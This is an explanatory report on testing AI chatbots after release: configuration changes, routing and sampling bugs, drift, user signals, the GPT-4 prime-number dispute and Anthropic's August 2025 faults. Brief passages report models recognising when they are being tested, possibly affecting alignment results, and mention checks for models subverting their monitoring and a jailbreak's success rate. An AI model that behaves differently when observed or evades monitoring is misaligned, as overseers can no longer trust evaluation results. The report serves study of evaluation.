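# Continuous evaluation and user-preference testing of AI systems after release

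## What is tested after an AI system is released

Continuous evaluation is the repeated testing of an AI system after its provider has released it to users. One part of it, user-preference testing, measures which answers people prefer through ratings, votes and experiments with live traffic. The systems tested are mostly chatbots and coding assistants built on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply to what a person types. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), so even a fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand affects many people.

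The model is only one component of the system people use, and much of the difficulty of testing after release comes from the other components.

### One request, step by step

When a user sends a question, a chat app adds settings that determine which model answers and how long it may reason. Many people never change these settings, so the provider's defaults apply. A provider can change the defaults without renaming the model. OpenAI did this on 10 January 2026, when it shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster responses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the same update also shortened the longer "Extended" setting by mistake, and OpenAI corrected the error on 4 February.

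The app also places a system prompt before the question. This is a set of standing instructions, which the user does not see, containing background information and guidance on how to behave. Anthropic's apps send one at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company revises the text periodically. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, but not the versions used in chats with web search turned on. A new system prompt can change a chatbot's manner without retraining. OpenAI used one in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

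Testing also covers routing, which in some products means choosing which model answers each question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, and smaller "mini" versions took over once a user had reached the usage limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, Fortune (2025) reported during the backlash that followed. A large provider also has to route requests between machines. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on each, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, its account of faults in August and September 2025.

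The chosen server holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Images must first pass through an encoder, which can fail independently. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three days after releasing them. OpenAI's *Changelog* advises customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

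Sampling turns the probabilities into text. Software draws one token at random, favoring likelier ones, adds it to the reply and repeats the process. Before each draw, Anthropic ranks the candidates by probability and keeps only as many of the top ones as it needs to reach a total of, typically, 0.99 or 0.999. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.095 and 0.005, a threshold of 0.99 keeps the first three, which add up to 0.995, and drops the fourth. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. In August 2025, a fault at this stage put Thai or Chinese characters in some of Claude's replies to English questions.

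The model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the app has to send the earlier conversation along with each new message. The provider decides how much of it to include. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in this step that made Claude Code, the company's programming tool, lose earlier context in the spring of 2026.

### What a model's name fixes

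A provider can change any of these parts in its own app and keep the model's name. Developers who build their own products have more control over which version they use. They reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and can usually request a snapshot, a dated version of the model that the provider promises not to change.

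Anthropic guarantees fixed weights for each model ID, the exact name that a developer's program sends, but not for the machinery around the weights, according to its *Model IDs and versioning*. This machinery includes the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers (programs that screen text for dangerous content). Changes to it occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic tells developers that they are the most likely cause of anything odd on a stable ID. Such changes are routine. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for API customers without changing the weights, according to an earlier entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*.

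| Part | In the provider's own app | Through Anthropic's API, by model ID |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Provider chooses the defaults and can move them | Developer chooses, within the limits on offer |
| System prompt | Provider can rewrite it | Developer writes it |
| Routing and safety classifiers | Provider can change them | Provider can change them |
| Weights | Provider can replace them | Fixed |
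| Sampling | Provider can change it | Provider can change the logic |
| Conversation history | Provider decides what to send | Mostly the developer's decision |

A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot with its date in the name, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates in the next generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot, and Anthropic says developers commonly get this wrong. Google sorts its names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A stable name points to a model that "usually" does not change, while a name such as gemini-flash-latest moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the model ChatGPT currently uses, and last changed on 7 October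 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for products that customers depend on.

Product names are even less specific. "ChatGPT" has referred to a long series of models. Its default became GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, and paying users could keep the older GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Even a version number may not identify a single model. In August 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chats but left a different version under the same name in its Work and Codex products. Defaults can also differ between customers. In October 2026, some subscribers had GPT-6.1 Terra in a preset where others had GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

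Testing a snapshot through the API gives good evidence about the model's weights but weaker evidence about what people get in the app. The problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 did not affect the API, so a researcher testing there would have found nothing wrong. AI companies also retire snapshots. OpenAI announces retirements in advance so that customers can test the replacement, but app users may have less say. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it automatically continued existing conversations on newer models.

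### Offline and online evaluation

Offline evaluation means running a system on a prepared set of questions and scoring the answers, without real users. For example, Anthropic tests Claude for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as a request about healthcare policy from a Democratic and a Republican point of view. A second Claude model grades whether the two answers match in depth and quality. Anthropic reports results in two settings, one of which is direct access through the API. Using two settings is sensible because a product adds a lot to its model.

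An offline test is convenient because a provider can repeat it exactly. Regression tests rely on this. The provider reruns questions that the system handled well before a change and looks for regressions, which are tasks the system now does less well. A regression test can only find problems in tasks that someone thought to include, and some qualities are hard to capture in a question set. When OpenAI adjusted the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks", which are the field's standard question sets.

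Online evaluation measures a system while real people use it. It usually goes with a staged rollout, in which the provider releases a change to a small share of users first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Engineers often call the first group a canary. If something does go wrong, the provider can return users to the previous version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI did this in June 2025 with a version of its o4-mini model that was less than a week old. The update was supposed to improve the length of responses, but OpenAI withdrew it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags (warnings about what a text contains), which a test of response length alone would not have detected.

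### What users' reactions can and cannot show

A user signal is something a user does that the provider interprets as a judgement. Ratings are the most familiar kind. A thumbs-down shows that an answer displeased the person who clicked, but not whether the answer was wrong or what other users thought of it. People who volunteer an opinion are also an unrepresentative sample. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant at 2025 workshops on the subject, held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

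Some products show users two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. The choice records a user's preference at that moment, but it can't establish that either answer is correct or that the preferred one will serve the user better.

Data on behaviour, such as whether people return the next day, switch to another model or leave a setting alone, covers everyone who uses the product and requires no effort from them, but it doesn't show why they act as they do. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium to make the tool faster, and users began to complain that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, yet most users stayed on medium, which on its own could have suggested that they were content. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

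Providers also use these signals to adjust the product. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router on when users switched models, how often they preferred its responses, and measured correctness. A misread signal can therefore change the system.

### From software monitoring to six categories

Developers were monitoring software after release before modern AI. Rao and colleagues write that by 2008 they were converging on DevOps, short for development and operations, which builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole life of a program. MLOps later did something similar for traditional machine-learning systems, such as those that sort mail or score loan applications. Language models are harder to monitor because they write free text, often with no single right answer to compare it with, and may answer the same request differently each time. Firms have proposed "LLMOps" for language models and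 "AgentOps" for systems that carry out tasks on their own. Rao and colleagues argue that the tools inherited from DevOps and MLOps cover only a small part of the measurement that advanced systems need.

OpenAI explained in 2023 that most measures improve with a new version of a model, but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", so it let developers stay on a dated version such as gpt-4-0314. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes this explanation.

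The vocabulary is still unsettled, and the report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is an attempt to organise it. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants. In their definition, the post-deployment period starts once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so the first small group in a staged rollout already counts. Monitoring is any type of measurement, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. How widely people adopt AI, or what it does to the economy, falls outside. The report divides the work into six categories:

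| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Noticing that a model has become stale |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Timing a task on given hardware and recording downtime |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Measuring how well people and the system work together over time |
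| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Checking whether a model tries to subvert its monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Comparing actual use with the acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Looking for side effects of use on other people |

Continuous evaluation and preference testing mainly concern functionality and human factors. They also concern operations when a fault in routing or sampling changes the answers, and large-scale impacts when a product harms people in ways that neither scores nor ratings reveal. Security and compliance have their own methods and are outside the scope of this report. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop participants' comments than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected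 the topic.

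## The argument that testing once is not enough

Rao and colleagues report wide agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release. People give several reasons for it, though, and the reasons don't all support the same kind of testing. Put as an argument, they come to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system behind a name changes after release.
2. What people ask changes, and so does the world they ask about.
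3. Tests before release cover a small and artificial sample of use, and some models can tell a test from real use.
4. People change how they use a system as they grow used to it.

Therefore a test result holds for a limited time.

The argument reflects an old problem about evidence, which Reynolds (2026) introduces in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but every one is also "grue", an invented word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined later. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Reynolds uses the puzzle mainly for claims about which ability a test measures, but it also applies to time. A record of good answers fits both "the system works"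 and "the system worked until today". Reynolds argues that a result carries over to a new setting only if the system, population, conditions, outcome and period match, or if someone shows separately that the differences don't matter. The argument's four premises are reasons to doubt that they match.

### Changes to the system

Providers do change systems without renaming them, as the updates to ChatGPT and Claude Code show. It is less clear whether the people running a system would notice every change that matters. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that holds live job interviews by video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews against a checklist covering delays, interruptions, frozen video and similar faults. Zhang and Esposito then compared the scores with a history of changes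 that they reconstructed from the firm's code.

Zara's overall score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations after adjusting for differences in how strict the reviewers were. Most of the movement happened between software releases. The largest jump came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last release, and nothing in the records explains it. The firm may have changed a setting kept outside the code, or the vendor may have updated the model without changing its name. The mix of interviews may also have shifted, since software jobs grew from 17% to 27% of the total between March and May. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and a shift in the interviews would not be evidence that the system itself had changed, but which explanation is right makes little difference to a firm relying on an old test result.

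### Changes in the questions and in the world

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how prompts differ between periods, users and places. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that members of the public had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum took the opening prompts of the English conversations and built 192 settings in which the training prompts differed from the test prompts. In each setting, they trained one copy of a small open model (7 to 14 billion parameters) on the training prompts and their replies, and another copy on the same amount of data that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which copy better answered each of 100 test prompts.

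| What differed | Similarity of the prompts (1 = identical) | Lost to the matched rival | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, was 0.96 for pairs of random samples. User groups differed in when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent a day. The places were nine cities, states and regions, including Paris, Tokyo and California. Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as a "73% average loss", which is the share of comparisons lost, averaged over all settings. It does not mean that answers became 73% worse.

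Time had a modest effect, which grew as the gap between training and testing lengthened. The design may understate the effect, because both copies were trained on data from the early months and only the rival was also trained on data from the later ones. The results for user groups and places are so lopsided that something besides the subject of the prompts may be involved. For instance, heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly, so the matched copy may have been trained on near-copies of the test questions. The study is good evidence that prompts change, but weaker evidence about large general chatbots, which are trained on far more varied material than these small models were.

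Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, come closer to the premise, because they kept each model fixed and varied only the date of the questions. They ran 19 open models on 12 datasets of material with known dates, including patents, court citations, medical abstracts and software vulnerabilities. They also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on two of the datasets. Their results show that a fixed model's score can move in either direction as the questions become more recent. Both OpenAI models got worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites and better at answering questions about the news.

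They then tested how well past scores predict the next one. Suppose a model gets 80%, 76%, 72% and 68% on questions from four successive years. Benchmarks usually pool all the questions, which here gives 74%. The latest year alone gives 68%, a better guess if the decline continues. Across the 19 models, using only the latest score reduced the average prediction error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, it reduced the error by 45.1%. The error there more than doubled when the score was twelve months old instead of one.

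Rankings of models may stay accurate longer than their scores. The latest monthly score predicted a model's next result better than its long-run average did, but it was no better for choosing the best model, because much of the error was common to all the models. Over several years, the rankings changed too. For yearly choices, methods that took dates into account roughly halved the number of times the chosen model trailed the best one by more than two percentage points.

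Exam questions and professional documents differ from live conversations. A model may also do worse on recent material partly because its training ended earlier, but this supports the premise, since it is one way a frozen model becomes outdated.

### What tests before release miss

A test can accurately measure performance on its own questions and still be a poor guide to performance in real use. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting-recognition competition in which the training samples came from census workers and the official test samples came from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on the census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. Reynolds gives a more recent example, in which vendors advertised that the design of their legal research tools kept the tools from inventing material. A later evaluation found invented material in responses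 to more than 17% of queries.

The model may also recognise the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model they tested scored highest.

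Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test, which does not show that they behave differently during one. However, OpenAI has written that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

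This premise supports a slightly different conclusion from the others. If a pre-release test was unrepresentative, its result was unreliable from the first day and did not become less reliable over time. That is a reason to test at least once on real use, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone needs to test repeatedly.

### How users adapt

There is less evidence for the fourth premise. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from different periods and found that later ones tended to be longer, more elaborate and less casual, with explicit instructions about format. This would be expected if people were learning to use a chatbot, but the comparison pools all users, so newcomers with different habits could produce the same pattern. One participant in the NIST workshops wanted a way to document "interpretive drift", meaning how people change their behaviour through using these systems.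 Rao and colleagues list this kind of change among the gaps in current knowledge.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) adds that systems that act on their own can change the conditions of their later tests. For example, a coding agent may spend its second month working on files it wrote in its first. Studying how long use affects users requires different methods, such as following the same people over time.

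### Objections

The first premise, that the system changes, would not hold for a frozen system. A provider's snapshot fixes only the weights, and only until the provider retires it. But an organisation can keep the whole system fixed by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines with the same software, settings and instructions. The old score would then still hold for the old questions, and running them again would show little except random variation.

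The argument still applies to a frozen system, because the questions, the users and the world change. Thomas and colleagues tested frozen open models, and the models' old scores still became poorer guides to how they performed on new material. The owner of a frozen system therefore needs to test it on new questions taken from current use, rather than repeat the old test. If the questions can't change either, as when a system sorts a closed archive of old letters, one good test on a sample of the letters is enough.

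Better testing before release would weaken the third premise, and OpenAI has a promising method. Its researchers take recent conversations with a released model, remove the model's reply from each, have the new candidate write another, and count how often the candidate misbehaves. They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before they could look at real usage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

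*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay gave a better estimate than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 comparisons, and than deliberately difficult prompts in all 4. In the replay, models showed awareness of being tested about as often as in real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explore a version that uses public conversations, for outside evaluators without access to a provider's data.

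Replaying real users' conversations through a new model answers the complaint that tests are artificial. But the method depends on continued observation, because the conversations come from people using an earlier release and OpenAI checks its forecasts against real traffic afterwards. Because a replay keeps the user's words as they were, it also can't show how people would have responded to the new model, or what they will ask once they have learned what it can do.

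Participants in the NIST workshops called the cost of repeated testing significant. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives figures for a continuing comparison of AI agents that play games. Adding 16 models cost $639,100, while testing them all on a uniform schedule would have cost $1.806 million. Rechecks among existing entries cost $11,700. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a way to save money by predicting a new model's remaining benchmark scores from a few known ones. With five known scores, the typical error was 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1. With ten, it was 5.1% for both. Such predictions assume that a model's strengths follow the usual pattern, so they could easily miss a fault that damages only one skill.

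Frequent testing also raises false alarms because scores vary by chance, and somebody has to investigate each alarm. Zhang and Esposito raise a stronger objection by proving, in a simple model of a firm's decisions, that testing has no value if the results can't affect what the firm repairs. At micro1, results arrived about every two weeks, while the firm released changes to Zara three times in five months. The objection is a good reason not to test faster than anyone can act on the results, but it doesn't justify testing only once.

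Another worry is that the argument gives companies an excuse to skimp on testing. If only real use reveals how a system behaves, a company in a hurry can release it and let customers find the faults. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points to the incentives for rapid deployment, and one workshop participant complained of a "move fast and break things" attitude even where the consequences are serious.

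The worry is justified, because the four premises don't specify how good the first test must be. Monitoring after release helps only if the harm is tolerable until someone notices it. A rollback can't undo the harm from bad medical advice that a user has already followed, and nobody can recall an open model once others have downloaded it. Developers therefore have to learn more before release when mistakes would be harder to reverse.

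Repeated testing can help before release too. Reviewers at micro1 also scored experimental versions of Zara, and by late June the average score for overall impression had fallen from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, although the checklist scores had barely changed. The problem never reached job applicants, but the records don't show whether the reviews prompted the repair.

### When to test again

Continuous evaluation does not require running every test all the time. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, says it does not. It distinguishes calendar-based reviews, constant monitoring, scheduled attempts to break the system, and reassessments triggered by events.

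Because systems change, a provider should test after release, when it can compare real use with its forecasts, and again after every later change. One average score is not enough to judge a change. After micro1's release of 12 April, Zara's overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures, such as dropped sessions, rose by 4.7 percentage points. Small changes can also add up. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which concerns systems that companies use internally, warns that a company may call each small change immaterial and never reassess their combined effect. A provider can guard against this by comparing the current system with both the previous version and the last version it tested fully.

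Tests at regular intervals are for changes that nobody recorded. Zhang and Esposito derive the best interval from three quantities. Let c be the cost of one round of testing, q the rate at which uncertainty about the system grows each week (measured as a variance), and κ the weekly cost to the firm of each unit of that uncertainty. Testing every h weeks costs c/h per week. If each test is precise, uncertainty climbs from near zero to qh before the next one, so it averages qh/2 and costs κqh/2 per week. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal:

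h = √(2c / κq)

Their estimate of q for Zara is about 0.0074. They had no figures for the costs, but if a round of testing cost $2,000 and κ were $40,000, the best interval would be about 3.7 weeks. If testing cost four times as much, the interval would double.

They also estimate how long a result stays informative. If micro1 stopped testing and released nothing new, then after about five weeks (plausibly 1 to 21) it could no longer tell whether a change as large as the April one had happened. This estimate depends heavily on the unexplained jump around 1 June. Without that jump, the remaining scores are consistent with no drift between releases. Where changes come in sudden steps like this, a firm might do better to decide how long it could accept a fault going unnoticed and test at least that often.

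Thomas and colleagues found that prediction error grows smoothly with age, so there is no clear age at which a score becomes out of date. They leave deciding when to re-evaluate to future work.

A provider needs to test again whenever usage shifts. It can detect shifts by comparing incoming prompts with its test questions, and because this check requires no scoring of answers, it can run constantly. But the check can't replace the test. In the LENS study, prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, yet the losses between groups were about twice as high. Some shifts are predictable, so a company that is about to open its product to a new country or profession can collect prompts from those users and test on them first.

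## When a change counts as degradation

When a test gives a worse result than last time, evaluators can use statistical methods to check whether the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, someone still has to decide whether the system has got worse or only changed.

Drift is any change over time in a system's behaviour, in what people ask of it or in how they judge it. Improvements count as drift too. A regression is a task or behaviour that worked before a particular change and works less well after it. Degradation is a real fall in the quality of what users receive, whatever its cause.

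A system degrades when its users receive lower quality than before, whether or not the system itself has changed. If an update makes a chatbot worse at writing Latin verse but nobody asks for Latin verse, the update has caused a regression but no degradation. A model that is never updated can still degrade, for example if it keeps naming the previous prime minister after a new one takes office. A claim that a system has degraded is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the users, the tasks and the period of comparison.

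### Four hard cases

A shorter answer that is still correct is a degradation only if the user needed the text that was removed. Suppose a chatbot used to answer a tax question with a figure and the working behind it, and now gives only the figure. Someone who wanted only the figure gets it faster, but an accountant who has to check the figure can no longer do so, which is a regression for that task. An update that shortens replies may also make harder answers wrong while leaving easy ones right, because language models often reach an answer by writing out the steps.

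A new output format can break a customer's program. Suppose a shop's software expects the bare number 42 but, after an update, receives "The answer is 42." A person reading a chat window might prefer the full sentence, but the shop's software fails. This is a regression for the shop and degradation for its customers, even though the model has lost no knowledge. Whether the provider is to blame is a separate question. The shop has a stronger complaint if its instructions asked for a bare number than if it merely relied on the model usually returning one.

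Whether an update degrades a model can depend on how a user weights its abilities. Suppose one raises a model's mathematics score from 70 to 80 and lowers its tone score from 80 to 72. For a user who weights mathematics at 10% and tone at 90%, the weighted average falls from 79 to 72.8. With the weights reversed, it rises from 71 to 79.2. Tests can't determine these weights, so a provider that publishes only one blended score has chosen whose interests count most.

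*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It reports that most of the feedback was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new models very smart and said the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". These accounts are a reason to report how capable a model is separately from how nice it is to work with, but they don't establish that users as a whole were worse off.

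The last case is a cheaper default setting that most users never change. This degrades the product for users who keep the default, unless they value the time or money saved more than the lost quality. The model can still do everything it could before, and anyone can restore the old setting, but degradation concerns what users receive, and these users now receive weaker answers.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

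The best-known dispute over these distinctions began in July 2023, when many enthusiasts already believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots on several tasks. In the most quoted one, they asked each model whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Its average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version often skipped the steps and answered only "No". The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

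All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero, though neither can do any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime". The long replies from March were also less impressive than they looked. In one, the model listed every prime it needed to try as a divisor of 19,997, then said that none of them worked, without doing any division.

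Narayanan and Kapoor explain the result by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive for companies to repeat for the same model. Companies can regularly repeat fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows. Fine-tuning shapes how the model responds and can bring out or suppress a capability. A changed answer to one prompt is evidence of changed behaviour but does not show that the model has lost a capability.

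A later version of the paper by Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in June, a drop of 33 percentage points, compared with 95 in the earlier version. The June score is about what a program that always outputs "composite" would get.

The March score is harder to explain as guessing. If the model still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84% overall. A model that nearly always guessed "prime" would have scored close to 50%. The choice of composites may explain the conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor, who left out every number with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range they used, have a factor that small, so an ordinary sample would be much easier. The March model may have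 been able to spot easy composites while only appearing to test the hard ones.

Another of Chen and colleagues' tests is better evidence of what changed. They asked the models to count "happy" numbers, which reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits (19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1). When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version had largely stopped benefiting from the request for step-by-step reasoning, but it was no worse at answering directly.

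The programming test is a real example of a format change that can break a customer's program. Chen and colleagues asked for "the code only" on 50 easy problems and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. These marks make code easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a later version of the paper, the pass rate instead rose from 52% to 70%. The code had improved, but a developer whose software ran the replies directly would still have seen most of them fail.

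The opposite happened with a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. The program required replies in a fixed format, which GPT-4 often failed to follow in March, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8% by June. Such large swings are poor evidence about ability when the score depends so heavily on format. In an instruction-following test, GPT-4's success rate at putting a one-word answer in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalized the first letter of the word.

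Other results were mixed. GPT-4 scored 86.6% on a medical exam in March and 82.4% in June, but 12.2% of its answers had changed, so the update had corrected some mistakes while adding others. It gained about two points on visual puzzles. A well-known trick for getting it to answer dangerous questions worked on 78% of them in March and 31% in June. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

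By the definitions above, the study found drift in both models and regressions for particular prompts. For a developer who depended on one of those prompts, the product had degraded. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and write that it is "little comfort" to frustrated users to hear that the ability still exists if they must find new prompts to bring it out. The study did not show that GPT-4 had lost ability or become worse for most people.

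### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Users can believe that a model is getting worse when it has not changed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the theory that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, but he was writing about an exception. In August 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse, while the models' weights stayed the same.

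The earliest was a routing error that began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more ordinary requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic does not explain why short requests got worse answers there.

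About 30% of people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each person sends many. If the error had affected 0.8% of messages independently, someone sending 50 messages would have had a one-in-three chance of encountering it. In practice the harm was more concentrated because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. The error was rarer among customers who bought Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and had extended the fix to its own platforms and Google's by 16 September. The rollout on Amazon's platform was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

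The stray Thai and Chinese characters came from a different fault. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and also caused obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. In its first public notice, which Willison quoted, Anthropic covered only the Opus models and said the problem in Opus 4.1 had lasted 56.5 hours. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

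The third fault involved a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's models compute next-token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could switch some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. For example, 0.3001 and 0.3004 are distinct at 32 bits but round to the same value at 16. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most likely could therefore identify different ones, and the most likely token was sometimes excluded from selection. Anthropic had noticed an effect of this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

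On 26 August 2025, Anthropic removed the workaround and released new sampling code meant to fix the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding another, unnoticed bug in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. For certain models and numbers of requests processed together, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Suppose the best next word has a probability of 60% and the runner-up has 30%. If the best word disappears from the list, the runner-up's probability rises to about 75%.

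The bug was also hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back for that model on 4 September. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a status notice that described the fault as fixed and named Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic also rolled the code back for Opus 3 after noticing complaints that fitted the same bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there as a precaution. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

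Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released them to a small group first. Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also too noisy. Initially, 0.8% of answers were misrouted, so even if all of those had been wrong, the average score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

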